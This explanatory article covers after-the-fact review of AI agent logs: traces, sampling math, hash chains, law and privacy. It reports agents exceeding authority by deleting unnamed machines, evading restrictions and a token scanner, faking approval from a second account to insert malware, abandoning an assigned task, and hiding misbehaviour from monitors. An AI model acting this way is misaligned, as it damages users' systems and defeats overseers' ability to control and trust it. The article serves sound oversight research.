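# After-the-fact review of AI agent action logs

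## What after-the-fact review is and how it works

After-the-fact review of AI agents means examining the record of an agent's actions after it has taken them. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by using tools to run commands, edit files and send requests to other computers. The record of one run is called a trace (or a log, transcript or trajectory). A person or another AI model reads the trace and looks for actions that did harm or that the user never wanted. Companies that run many agents rely on this review for much of their oversight, because the agents take far more actions than people could approve one at a time.

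OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a cleanup job inside the company that shows what a reviewer has to work with. The description is a summary by the AI model that OpenAI uses to read its agents' traces. A user had authorized a coding agent to delete three virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3 in the summary. The agent couldn't find those names where it looked. Without asking, it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, killed the processes running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be gone, and it stopped when the user objected.

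OpenAI (2026), in a post on how it runs its coding agent Codex, lists what the agent's logs can hold: the user's prompts, decisions to approve or refuse an action, the results of each tool call, and the network requests that the system allowed or blocked. For the cleanup job, such a trace would hold the instruction naming three machines, the search that found none of them, the commands run against three others, and the user's objection. If the developer keeps the model's reasoning, the trace would also hold whatever the agent wrote between the failed search and the first deletion. An ordinary security log would show that processes ended and files disappeared, as expected in a cleanup, so a reviewer would have to compare the commands with the instruction to see the mistake.

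### Live supervision, later review and the cases between

The alternative is live supervision, which checks an action before or while it happens and can block it. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes automated systems that monitor an agent as it acts and either stop it or call in a person. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, gives an example from inside the company. An agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. A classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous, flagged the commands before they ran. After-the-fact review cannot block an action. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research institute GovAI, calls it offline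 monitoring and defines it as review that happens after execution.

A good deal of real oversight falls between the two. A reviewer model may read a run in progress, a few minutes behind the agent. OpenAI built a monitor of this sort after one of its models kept working around restrictions on long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the monitor reads the run so far and can pause the session and alert the user. If a command has already run when the monitor reads it, the monitor can't stop that command but may be able to stop the next one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that if the agent keeps working while a flag awaits a decision, the rejected step may have had further effects by the time the rejection arrives.

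Review before a merge is another mixed case. At the self-driving company Nuro, agents work overnight and engineers review the finished code changes in the morning. This is live supervision of the code, since an engineer can still refuse the change, but it comes after the fact for everything else the agents did overnight. If an agent deleted a machine, for example, refusing its code change would not restore the machine.

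Review can also follow a complaint or an alarm. When security software at OpenAI reports that Codex did something unusual, an AI triage agent reads the Codex logs and passes its analysis to the security team. The reviewer knows roughly where to look, but only because a person or a program has already noticed a possible problem.

### The stages of a review

The first step is to record the agent's actions, and any gap in the record affects every later step. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) cites a test by METR, an independent evaluator, which found that Anthropic's internal monitoring entirely missed calls to subagents, which are helpers that the main agent starts. If the cleanup agent had handed the deletions to a subagent, a system with that gap could not have flagged them.

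The operator then chooses which traces to read and how closely. It can read all of them, a random sample, or only those from runs that involved something sensitive. Strong reviewer models are expensive, so developers often run cheap ones on everything and save the strong ones for riskier activity, as Charnock and colleagues describe. If the selection rule misclassifies a dangerous run as routine, the weakest reviewer gets it.

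A rule or a reviewer model screens the logs first. A rule might flag every run that deletes a machine, which would catch the cleanup job along with every legitimate cleanup that week. A reviewer model can compare the names in the instruction with the names in the commands. OpenAI's reviewer model grades what it finds from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers misaligned behaviour that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", such as deleting cloud data without asking. Level 4 covers actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan, and only test cases that OpenAI constructed have triggered it.

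Most first screens produce too many false alarms, so a slower, more careful filter rechecks what they flag. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for a live check built this way. The fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second stage cut that to 0.4%. But the share of dangerous actions that were missed rose from 6.6% to 17%, measured on just 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In after-the-fact review, too, adding a second filter reduces false alarms but misses more harmful actions. Developers test their reviewer models with planted test cases, which are traces constructed to contain a known harm. GovAI points out that Anthropic has reported how often the first screen flags these cases, but not how many the later filters pass on to a person.

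Escalation means passing a flagged trace to a further filter or to a person. A human reviewer has to decide whether the agent behaved as expected, made an honest mistake or did something that calls for action. That decision can require facts that aren't in the trace. In the cleanup job, a reviewer would want to know who owned machines 5, 6 and 7 and what was on them.

The remaining step is to respond, which can include undoing the damage, telling the people affected, fixing the system and retraining the model. After an agent deleted a company's database, the operator of the hosting platform restored the data and changed the software route the agent had used so that deletions made through it now take effect after a delay, according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. OpenAI paused access to its long-running model, turned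 the model's failures into new tests, trained it to hold on to instructions over long runs and then restored limited use. OpenAI could not fully undo one of those failures, in which the model got around its restrictions and posted a research result on a public code site. The company quickly closed the posting, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work.

### The basic measures

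Suppose a company's agents carry out 10,000 runs in a week, including the cleanup job, and a run counts as harmful if it destroys something the user did not name. The numbers below are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of all agent activity that is on record and open to review | The company has traces of 9,000 of the 10,000 runs, including the cleanup job: 90% |
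| Sampling rate | Share of covered activity that a reviewer reads | A reviewer model reads 900 of the 9,000 traces, again including the cleanup job: 10% |
| Base rate | How common harmful items are in the activity under review | The cleanup job and 8 others among the 900 did harm: 1% |
| Recall | Share of the harmful items read that the reviewer flags | It flags the cleanup job and 5 of the other 8: 67% |
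| False positive rate | Share of the harmless items read that the reviewer flags | It also flags 18 of the 891 harmless runs, say because they deleted machines the user did name: 2% |
| Precision | Share of flagged items that are in fact harmful | 6 of the 24 flags are right: 25% |
| Detection lag | Time from the harmful action to its discovery | The agent deletes machine 6 at noon on Monday and a person confirms it at noon on Wednesday: 48 hours |

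Three in four flags are false alarms, even though the false positive rate is only 2%, because harmless runs far outnumber harmful ones. Recall also covers only the runs the reviewer read. If harm is equally common in the rest of the week's activity, about 100 runs did damage, and the review found 6 of them.

### Why operators review later

The most obvious reason to review agents' actions after the fact is their volume. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. Reviewer models there flag roughly 100,000 traces a week, and people read about 50 of them, so even after the fact they see only one flag in 2,000. Waiting for people also delays the work. The paper quotes an Anthropic figure that its agent sessions are idle around 80% of the time,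 waiting for human input.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI that shows roughly how often live approval interrupts people. Of these actions, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent may act freely. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone. OpenAI had a second model review them instead. It approved 713 and refused 7, and only 3 of the refusals ended with a question to the user.

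When asked for permission, people nearly always give it. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to the company's August 2026 figures; an earlier post put the rate at 93%. That alone does not prove carelessness, since most of the commands are harmless, but the same users reject 39% of the agent's plans. In a more telling experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful than usual, and Anthropic published the result to support a change to its product. Still, the decline over a session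 looks a lot like fatigue.

Many users stop answering permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the permission checks switched off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users, so they are still paying attention. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely watched their agents work. They noticed trouble from cues such as an unusually long run, and otherwise read the results at the end.

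These figures are evidence against live approval by people, but not against live supervision in general, since Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Later review can examine actions that a live check wrongly allows or never covers. The model that Trębacz and colleagues describe, for instance, checks only requests to leave the sandbox. Later review also covers the whole run, so it can expose a forbidden sequence whose steps would each pass on their own. One OpenAI agent got a forbidden login token past a scanner by splitting it into two fragments and rejoining them when the program ran.

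Finding an error late is tolerable when someone can still repair the damage, which seems to be the usual case. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Even that small share amounts to many actions, and the estimate came from a model that saw each call in isolation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people must supervise agents during execution, because reviewing outputs does not reliably catch their errors and some of those errors are costly or irreversible. Reviewing a full trace answers part of this objection, since a trace holds much more than the output, but it cannot undo irreversible errors. Partnership on AI would decide case by case, giving live checks the most weight where the stakes are high, the action is hard to undo and the agent has wide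 freedom in using its tools.

### Three purposes

Operators may want three different things from later review, and a programme can be good at one of them and poor at the others.

The most obvious purpose of after-the-fact review is to find individual harms so that someone can act on them. This requires wide coverage and high recall, and a short lag if the damage can spread. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. No agent in these cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all if applied. The catalogue can only include incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed, so it provides little evidence about harms that are harder to detect.

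Review can also measure how common a behaviour is. A modest random sample may be enough, and a delay before review hardly matters, but the result depends heavily on which traces are reviewed. Anthropic had a model re-grade sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those under its classifier. These rates don't show how common such harm is across all sessions. Finding what the first screen missed requires reading a sample of the traces it passed, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends.

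The remaining purpose is to discourage misconduct by the people who instruct agents, or conceivably by the agents themselves. That works only if they expect a review and care about its outcome. OpenAI checks its models' written reasoning for thoughts about how they will be graded or monitored. In the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used in the cleanup job, it found a fair number of such thoughts in some artificial tests and almost none in simulations of ordinary use. If that reasoning reflects what the model considers, the model seldom thinks about being audited during ordinary work, so the prospect of an audit would do little to deter it.

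## What the record must contain

A reviewer can catch a harmful action only if the record contains enough detail to distinguish it from a harmless one. In OpenAI's cleanup job, that detail was in the arguments (the inputs an agent passes to a tool), because they listed the wrong machines.

### What a usable trace holds

The trace therefore needs to record tool calls in full, with their arguments and results. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built HarnessAudit, a system for auditing agents from their traces, and its log format is a reasonable model. Each tool-call record holds the tool's name, the arguments and the result, along with a timestamp, a sequence number and identifiers for the run and the agent. For a message between agents, the format stores the sender, the recipient and the text. When several agents work at once, a reviewer may need the sequence numbers to tell whether one agent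 deleted a file before or after another asked for it.

The trace should also include what the model saw, including its instructions and the files and web pages it read. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or a tool result, a technique called prompt injection, and a log of commands alone would show the harmful act without its cause. An operator's instructions can also mislead an agent. In some cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into real systems after receiving prompts that incorrectly stated they had no internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggests that this error may have led Claude to question whether the systems it saw were real. A reviewer who had the commands but not the prompt might conclude that the model had knowingly attacked a real company.

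The record must also show the authority behind each action: which user gave the task, which account the agent used, what permissions it had and who approved any exception. A note that an action was approved isn't enough, because an agent can fake the approval. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is, describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which an agent tried to get malware into an open-source project. The agent hid the malware inside a real bug fix, then used a second account it controlled to approve the change. A reviewer could identify that approval as fake only if the record tied both accounts to the same agent.

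Sub-agents need their own traces, linked to the agent that started them. Because Anthropic had kept sub-agent logs, it could include them when it searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

Finally, a tool can report success without showing what its action destroyed. HarnessAudit saves snapshots of the environment before and after each run, so an auditor can check what changed. In the cleanup job, a snapshot of machine 6 would have shown whether the agent destroyed unsaved work, and might have let someone restore it. Copying large systems for every run would take a lot of time and storage, but an operator could take snapshots only before destructive commands.

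### Evidence the agent cannot write

An agent that has made a mistake, or has something to hide, may give a misleading account of its work. Liu and colleagues therefore collect all their evidence from channels that the agents cannot manipulate or anticipate. Before a run, a task file sets out the goal, the tools and a set of hidden rules, but the agents see only the goal, their roles and the tools. During the run, the software around the agents logs their tool calls and messages. After the run, the auditor loads the hidden rules and checks the log against them. For instance, if an agent handling one customer's refund opens another customer's order, the auditor can detect it by comparing the order number in the tool call with the permitted one. Fixed rules decide such cases, while a language model judges looser questions, such as whether the agent's steps made sense.

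The researchers ran ten combinations of model and agent software on 210 tasks in areas such as finance, healthcare and office work. Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code had the highest score for task completion, 0.82 out of 1, but scored only 0.43 for staying within its boundaries. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.56 for completion and 0.77 for staying within its boundaries. Among runs that met the strictest completion threshold, average compliance ranged from 0.30 to 0.76 across the ten combinations, so a reviewer who checked only for completion would have passed many runs that broke a rule. Agents did worst on access to resources such as client records. Teams of agents also did worse than single agents, scoring 0.64 for compliance in the use of tools, compared with 0.91.

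Gemini had the best overall score, 0.41, which is compliance multiplied by a weighted measure of performance. (The paper's text gives the best score as 0.32, but its results table and scoring formula both point to 0.41.) The scoring is strict. Each call to a forbidden tool deducts 0.30 and each call to an unnecessary one deducts 0.15, so four forbidden calls bring the score for that kind of violation to zero. The agents never saw the rules, so the scores measure how often they crossed boundaries that the benchmark's designers thought sensible, not how often they disobeyed instructions.

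HarnessAudit's independence from the agent also depends on the setup. For Claude Code and Codex, it reads session files that the agent software writes to disk. On a developer's own computer, a coding agent with command-line access may well run under an account that can edit those files. To keep the log independent, the operator would then have to copy each record to another system as soon as the software produces it.

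An agent's written reasoning is weaker evidence still, because it is the agent's own account and training can distort it. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that it had accidentally let models' reasoning influence their training rewards, including in 5.1% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models. Rewarding the reasoning can teach a model to write what the grader rewards, and Mythos Preview was better than other models at hiding misbehaviour from monitors that read its reasoning.

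Even so, agents' own notes can reveal a problem, though clean notes are poor evidence that there isn't one. In another case at Anthropic, several agents were searching for training data that looks harmless but makes a model misbehave. One decided to stop looking for new methods and only polish old ones, and wrote this in a notebook that the agents shared. Others followed. According to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an essay on the blog yage.ai, the automated scores looked normal throughout, and people learned of the refusal only when someone opened the notebook three days later.

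### Append-only and hash-chained logs

An append-only log accepts new entries but does not let anyone change or delete old ones. Developers usually build one by giving the agent software permission to send entries to a log server but not to edit existing ones. The server's administrators, and anyone who steals their credentials, may still be able to alter the log, but a hash chain makes such tampering detectable.

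A hash function turns a text of any length into a short value, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and finding a different text that gives it is practically impossible. In a hash chain, each entry's hash is computed from the previous entry's hash and the entry's own text. If *e*ₙ is the text of entry *n* and *H* is the hash function, then the entry's hash is *h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *e*ₙ), where ‖ means joining the two. Here is a simplified log of the cleanup job, with invented hashes cut to four characters.

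| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12:00:01, search for machines 1, 2 and 3, none found | 0000 | 7a1c |
| 2 | 12:00:09, delete machine 6, succeeded | 7a1c | e94b |
| 3 | 12:04:30, user objects, agent stops | e94b | 30d2 |

The logging software joins the starting value 0000 to the text of entry 1 and hashes the result to get 7a1c. It does the same with 7a1c and entry 2 to get e94b, then with e94b and entry 3 to get 30d2. It sends 30d2 to a separate system with different administrators.

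Suppose someone edits entry 2 to read "machine 2", which the user had authorized the agent to delete. An auditor who recomputes the hash gets 5f08 instead of e94b. The forger can replace e94b with 5f08, but then has to recompute entry 3's hash, which becomes b716. The altered log is consistent with itself, but its last hash no longer matches the 30d2 stored on the other system. Removing entry 3 fails the same check, because the log would then end in e94b. Without the outside copy of the last hash, a forger who could rewrite the whole log would leave no sign of it.

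A hash chain can't detect an event that nobody logged, or an entry that was false when the software wrote it. To catch missing entries, the yage.ai essay suggests that an independent service issue a receipt for each request before letting it proceed. An automated check would later match receipts to log entries, and a receipt with no matching entry would reveal a gap.

### Two recording failures at Anthropic

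Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* discloses two failures that show why it matters which part of the record is missing. In one, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic wasn't logging this employee's AI use, and its after-the-fact monitoring didn't cover it. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and these were also unmonitored. One deleted a large number of jobs.

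Anthropic found out because people noticed the missing jobs. It believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs but, as ai.rud.is points out, it has no record to confirm this. If the sub-agent had copied data instead, there might have been no damage to notice. Anthropic now has blocking controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping their permission checks. At the time of the report, its monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters. On 31 August Anthropic announced that it had extended monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents and was building controls to stop staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

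The other failure lasted eleven months. Anthropic uses classifiers to block requests for help with biological weapons, but from May 2025 to April 2026 they did not run on the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) explains that a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flags, so traffic that deserved a flag "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". Anyone watching the flags would have seen no sign of misuse on these platforms, whether or not any occurred.

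This time Anthropic still had the conversations. It ran a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, over every message sent in those months, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which testers deliberately tried to elicit harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the exercises. They found a handful of conversations with potential for both harmless and harmful use, but no clearly concerning misuse. The review could still have missed misuse, because it relied on Sonnet 5 to recognize dangerous conversations and staff read only 92 transcripts. Even so, Anthropic could investigate these conversations far more thoroughly than the deleted jobs. It concluded that other undiscovered gaps of this kind were now more likely.

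Simple precautions could have exposed the contractor gap much sooner. The yage.ai essay recommends that logging not depend on any switch that controls blocking, and that operators regularly send known violations through their filters to check that they trigger an alarm. One such test on the contractor platforms would have revealed the fault by producing no flag.

### What the law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These systems include many used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for organizations that use the systems. Other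 laws, particularly on data protection, can change that period.

These duties do not apply yet. EU legislators have postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Even then, the Act will leave much of agent logging to the operator. An agent that cleans up a company's virtual machines would normally fall outside the high-risk category. Article 12 also doesn't mention tool calls, sub-agents or protection against tampering. It sets detailed requirements only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data.

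Most American rules on logging predate AI agents. The security controls in Special Publication 800-53, from the US standards institute NIST, call for audit records that show what happened, when and where it happened, its source and outcome, and who or what was involved. They also call for protecting those records from unauthorized changes and deletion. NIST's controls are mandatory for federal agencies but optional for most private companies. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have worked on a standard specifically for logging in AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970.

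The EU's six-month minimum would have been too short for Anthropic's searches. If the company had kept conversations for only six months, it would already have lost about the first five months of them when it discovered the contractor gap in April 2026. Anthropic did not find one of its unauthorized intrusions, from January 2026, until August.

### Privacy and zero-retention contracts

Some customers pay for AI services on the condition that the provider keeps none of their data. Anthropic intends to move towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models, even for these customers. According to ai.rud.is, its main argument is that an attacker can spread a hacking campaign or weapons project over many requests that each look harmless. Anthropic has also seen attackers use stolen accounts against the account holders' own systems and staff, and it caught several of these attacks only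 by looking across many requests over time.

A trace complete enough for a good review may also contain medical details, source code and passwords, and a thief could steal any stored copy or a court could demand it. EU data protection law requires organizations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. The ai.rud.is commentary predicts that heavily regulated customers will start leaving. A 30-day retention period may be long enough to catch a campaign in progress, but it would do little for failures that take months to surface.

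As a compromise, the customer can keep the full trace while the provider keeps only the hashes. The provider could later verify that a trace was unaltered, but couldn't search it for attacks. Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain, so to handle deletion requests, an operator can store the sensitive text separately and put only its hash in the chain. The hash is computed with a secret random value so that nobody can recover a short text by guessing. Deleting the text and the random value then leaves the chain intact.

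Confidentiality is a weaker objection when a developer logs its own agents, as in the deleted-jobs case. Employees still have privacy interests, but no customer contract prevents the developer from keeping the traces for a year or more.

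## How sampling and delay limit what review can find

Even a complete log helps only if someone reads the relevant part, and companies with many agents read only a small share of their logs. The smallest safe share depends mostly on how often a harm recurs and how much damage it does before anyone learns of it.

### The chance of catching anything

Suppose the record contains *k* harmful runs. The reviewer reads each run with probability *s*, the sampling rate, and flags a harmful run that it reads with probability *r*, its recall. It therefore catches any particular harmful run with probability *sr* and misses it with probability 1 − *sr*. If the misses are independent of one another, it misses all *k* with probability (1 − *sr*)ᵏ, so

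chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − *sr*)ᵏ

In the earlier example of an invented company, the reviewer read 10% of the recorded runs and flagged two thirds of the harmful ones among them, so *sr* is about 0.067. The review has a 6.7% chance of catching a single harmful run, a 50% chance of catching at least one of ten, and a 95% chance of catching at least one of 44. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance requires about 3/(*sr*) harmful runs. Reading a small sample can therefore work well against a recurring fault, since catching one instance may lead the operator to the rest.

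Random selection satisfies only half of the independence assumption. It makes the reading of one run independent of the reading of another, but it doesn't make the reviewer's misses independent. A reviewer model that fails to compare machine names in one cleanup job will probably fail to do so in the next one too. In the extreme case, the reviewer recognizes either every harm of a given kind or none, and *r* is the chance that it recognizes them all. The formula then becomes *r*(1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ), which never exceeds *r*. Real reviewers fall somewhere between this extreme and full independence. If the company's reviewer read every run and ten were harmful, the chance of catching at least one would be 99.998% under the independent formula and 67% in the extreme case.

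Adding more reviewer models has limited benefit because they tend to miss the same items. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers' families whether one sentence followed from another and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. By the standard formula, *m* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *φ* are equivalent to *m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*φ*) independent judges. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and no number of similar models could exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a smaller effect, with ten judges equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and found that changing the model family or prompt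 style did not eliminate the shared errors.

Neither experiment used agent traces, but *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) did. Two models scanned transcripts for cases in which an agent could see the answers to its test. Of 62 cases that people confirmed, one model caught 52 and the other 32. Together they caught 53, only one more than the better model caught alone. If their misses had been independent, they would have caught about 57. The models may share even more misses than these figures show, because the people confirming the cases could see what the models had flagged and may have overlooked some that both missed. A second reader probably adds more if it has different evidence, such as a snapshot of the machines after the run.

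### Whole runs or single exchanges

The same sampling rate can give very different results depending on what the operator samples. Suppose seven runs are harmful, the operator reads 0.2% of runs from beginning to end, and the reviewer recognizes every harmful run they read. The chance of catching at least one of the seven is 1 − 0.998⁷, or about 1.4%.

Suppose the operator instead reads 0.2% of individual exchanges, and a single harmful run contains 500 exchanges that reveal the harm. The chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰, about 63%. The operator reads roughly the same amount, but spreads it across nearly every long run rather than a few. If only five exchanges reveal the harm, the chance falls to about 1%.

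The chance of catching an attack therefore depends heavily on how many messages reveal it, and for some attacks that number is small. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) built about 6,200 test traces, with a model writing the agent's part, and marked where each harmful one went wrong. They measured the stretch from the agent's first commitment to something harmful to the tool call that completed the attack. The typical stretch was 10 messages when a user had split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, and 2 when the attack came through a prompt injection. A reviewer who read 0.2% of messages would see part of a 10-message stretch about 2% of the time and part of a 2-message stretch about 0.4% of the time. These figures somewhat understate the chance of detection, because messages after the attack may also reveal it.

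They are also optimistic because a single exchange, such as the deletion of machine 6, often looks fine without the instruction behind it. An operator who samples exchanges would at least have to attach the user's instruction to each one, which reduces the saving. Sampling by exchange works well for finding long-running misbehaviour that is recognizable at almost any point, but poorly for finding one bad command.

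### What a clean sample proves

Some runs may be harmful even if a reviewer reads *n* of them and finds no harm. If a share *p* of all runs is harmful, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a clean sample supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. If the reviewer has recall *r*, meaning they catch a share *r* of the harmful runs they read, the bound rises to 3/(*nr*). Mohl and colleagues used this reasoning to plan their own reading. To rule out a 5% rate, they needed about 75 clean transcripts from a reviewer with 80% recall and about 120 from one with 50%. They assumed that transcripts were independent, but runs that repeat the same task with the same settings provide less information than the same number of independent runs.

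Random sampling works well for finding common misbehaviour. If an agent does something wrong in 0.8% of its runs, a perfect reviewer needs only about 375 random runs for a 95% chance of seeing an example. A safety team could read that many in a few weeks. For a harm that occurs once in a million runs, the same chance would require about three million runs. Even if the reviewer finds no harm in a sample of 375, there could still be up to 80,000 harmful runs among ten million.

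Developers can try to forecast the rare cases instead. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each of many queries was to elicit a given bad behaviour. The highest probability they saw rose predictably as they tried more queries, so they could extend the trend to up to a thousand times more queries than they had tested. A developer can learn from such a forecast that a behaviour will probably turn up in use, but can't use it to find the run in which it did. The developer also has to name the behaviour beforehand.

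### Why most flags are false alarms

Reading everything would remove the sampling problem, but then false alarms take over. Write *b* for the base rate and *f* for the false positive rate. Out of *N* traces the reviewer correctly flags *rbN* and wrongly flags *f*(1 − *b*)*N*, so

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The table applies this to ten million traces, all read by a reviewer with 80% recall.

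| Base rate | Harmful traces | Correct flags | False alarms at *f* = 1% | Precision | False alarms at *f* = 0.01% | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 80,000 | 99,000 | 45% | 990 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 | 99,900 | 7% | 999 | 89% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 99,990 | 0.8% | 1,000 | 44% |
| 1 in a million | 10 | 8 | 100,000 | 0.008% | 1,000 | 0.8% |

About half the flags are right when *f* equals *rb*, so the false positive rate has to be about as low as the rate of harm. In the third row, where *f* is 1%, people who read 50 flags a week would find about two harmful traces every five weeks, even though the reviewer model had flagged 800 such traces.

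Benchmark results don't show this because benchmarks contain so many harmful examples. On a test set that is half harmful, the reviewer with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate would have a precision of 99%. Pramod and colleagues avoid precision-based scores for this reason and report recall at a fixed false positive rate. But they allow that rate to be as high as 10%, which would mean about a million false alarms in ten million mostly harmless traces. A good benchmark result at 10% is therefore weak evidence that a company could use the reviewer on all its traffic.

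### Reading more where the risk is

An operator can find more harmful runs with the same amount of reading by sampling risky runs at a higher rate. Suppose 500 of a company's 10,000 runs touched production systems. The company reads the logs of 20% of those (100 runs) and 1% of the other 9,500 (95 runs), and finds 4 harmful runs among the 100 and 1 among the 95.

The raw share of harmful runs, 5 in 195 or 2.6%, overstates the overall rate because risky runs are overrepresented in the sample. To correct for this, the operator divides each harmful run by its chance of selection. Each of the 4 sampled at 20% counts as 1/0.20 = 5 runs, and the one sampled at 1% counts as 1/0.01 = 100. The estimate is 20 + 100 = 120 harmful runs, or 1.2% of all runs. If that is right, reading 195 runs spread evenly would have found only two or three harmful ones instead of five. But the weighted estimate is less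 certain than one from an even sample, because 100 of the 120 come from a single run. By a standard measure of effective sample size, the 195 weighted reads estimate the overall rate about as precisely as 105 random ones would.

The image-sharing site Pinterest has measured rule-breaking content this way every day for over a year, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues describe in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026). An item's chance of selection rises with its views and with a risk score from the site's safety models. The formula adds a small constant to every score so that every item can be selected. A language model then labels the sample, and the software divides by the selection probabilities, as in the example above. Because the risk score affects only which items are labelled, a less accurate score makes the estimate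 noisier but doesn't bias it.

The labeller's own mistakes do bias it. With a true rate *b*, the labeller reports a rate of *rb* + *f*(1 − *b*), and solving for *b* gives the correction

true rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

A reviewer with 80% recall (*r*) and a 1% false positive rate (*f*) would report a harm rate of 1.79% when the true rate is 1%. When harms are rare, false positives cause most of the error, so Dobi and colleagues tune their labeller mainly to avoid them. They also estimate *r* and *f* on items drawn by the same sampling method, because a hand-picked test set might be easier to label than real traffic.

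Reviewing the 1% of routine runs can reveal harms that risk scores miss, because the scores reflect harms that somebody has already thought of, and an unforeseen one may well occur in a run that looks routine. If the operator in the example reviewed only the risky runs, they would find about eight harmful runs instead of five, all among the 500, but would never learn about the 100 or so elsewhere.

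The US Internal Revenue Service audits about 15,000 randomly chosen returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, and separately targets returns that look suspicious. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) replayed the random audits of 2006 to 2014 to compare ways of choosing 600 returns a year. Always picking the returns that a model ranked highest recovered $43.6 million, against $12.7 million for random picks, but the resulting estimate of average underpayment was off by 16.4%. Choosing a tenth of the audits at random cut the error to 6.1% and reduced the amount recovered by about $2 million. Risk-weighted selection, with the correction for selection chances, recovered $41.5 million. Its errors largely cancelled out, averaging 0.4%, but individual estimates typically missed by around 30%. An operator who wants a dependable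 estimate every week would need to choose a fairly large share of reviews at random.

### Random thinning and predictable gaps

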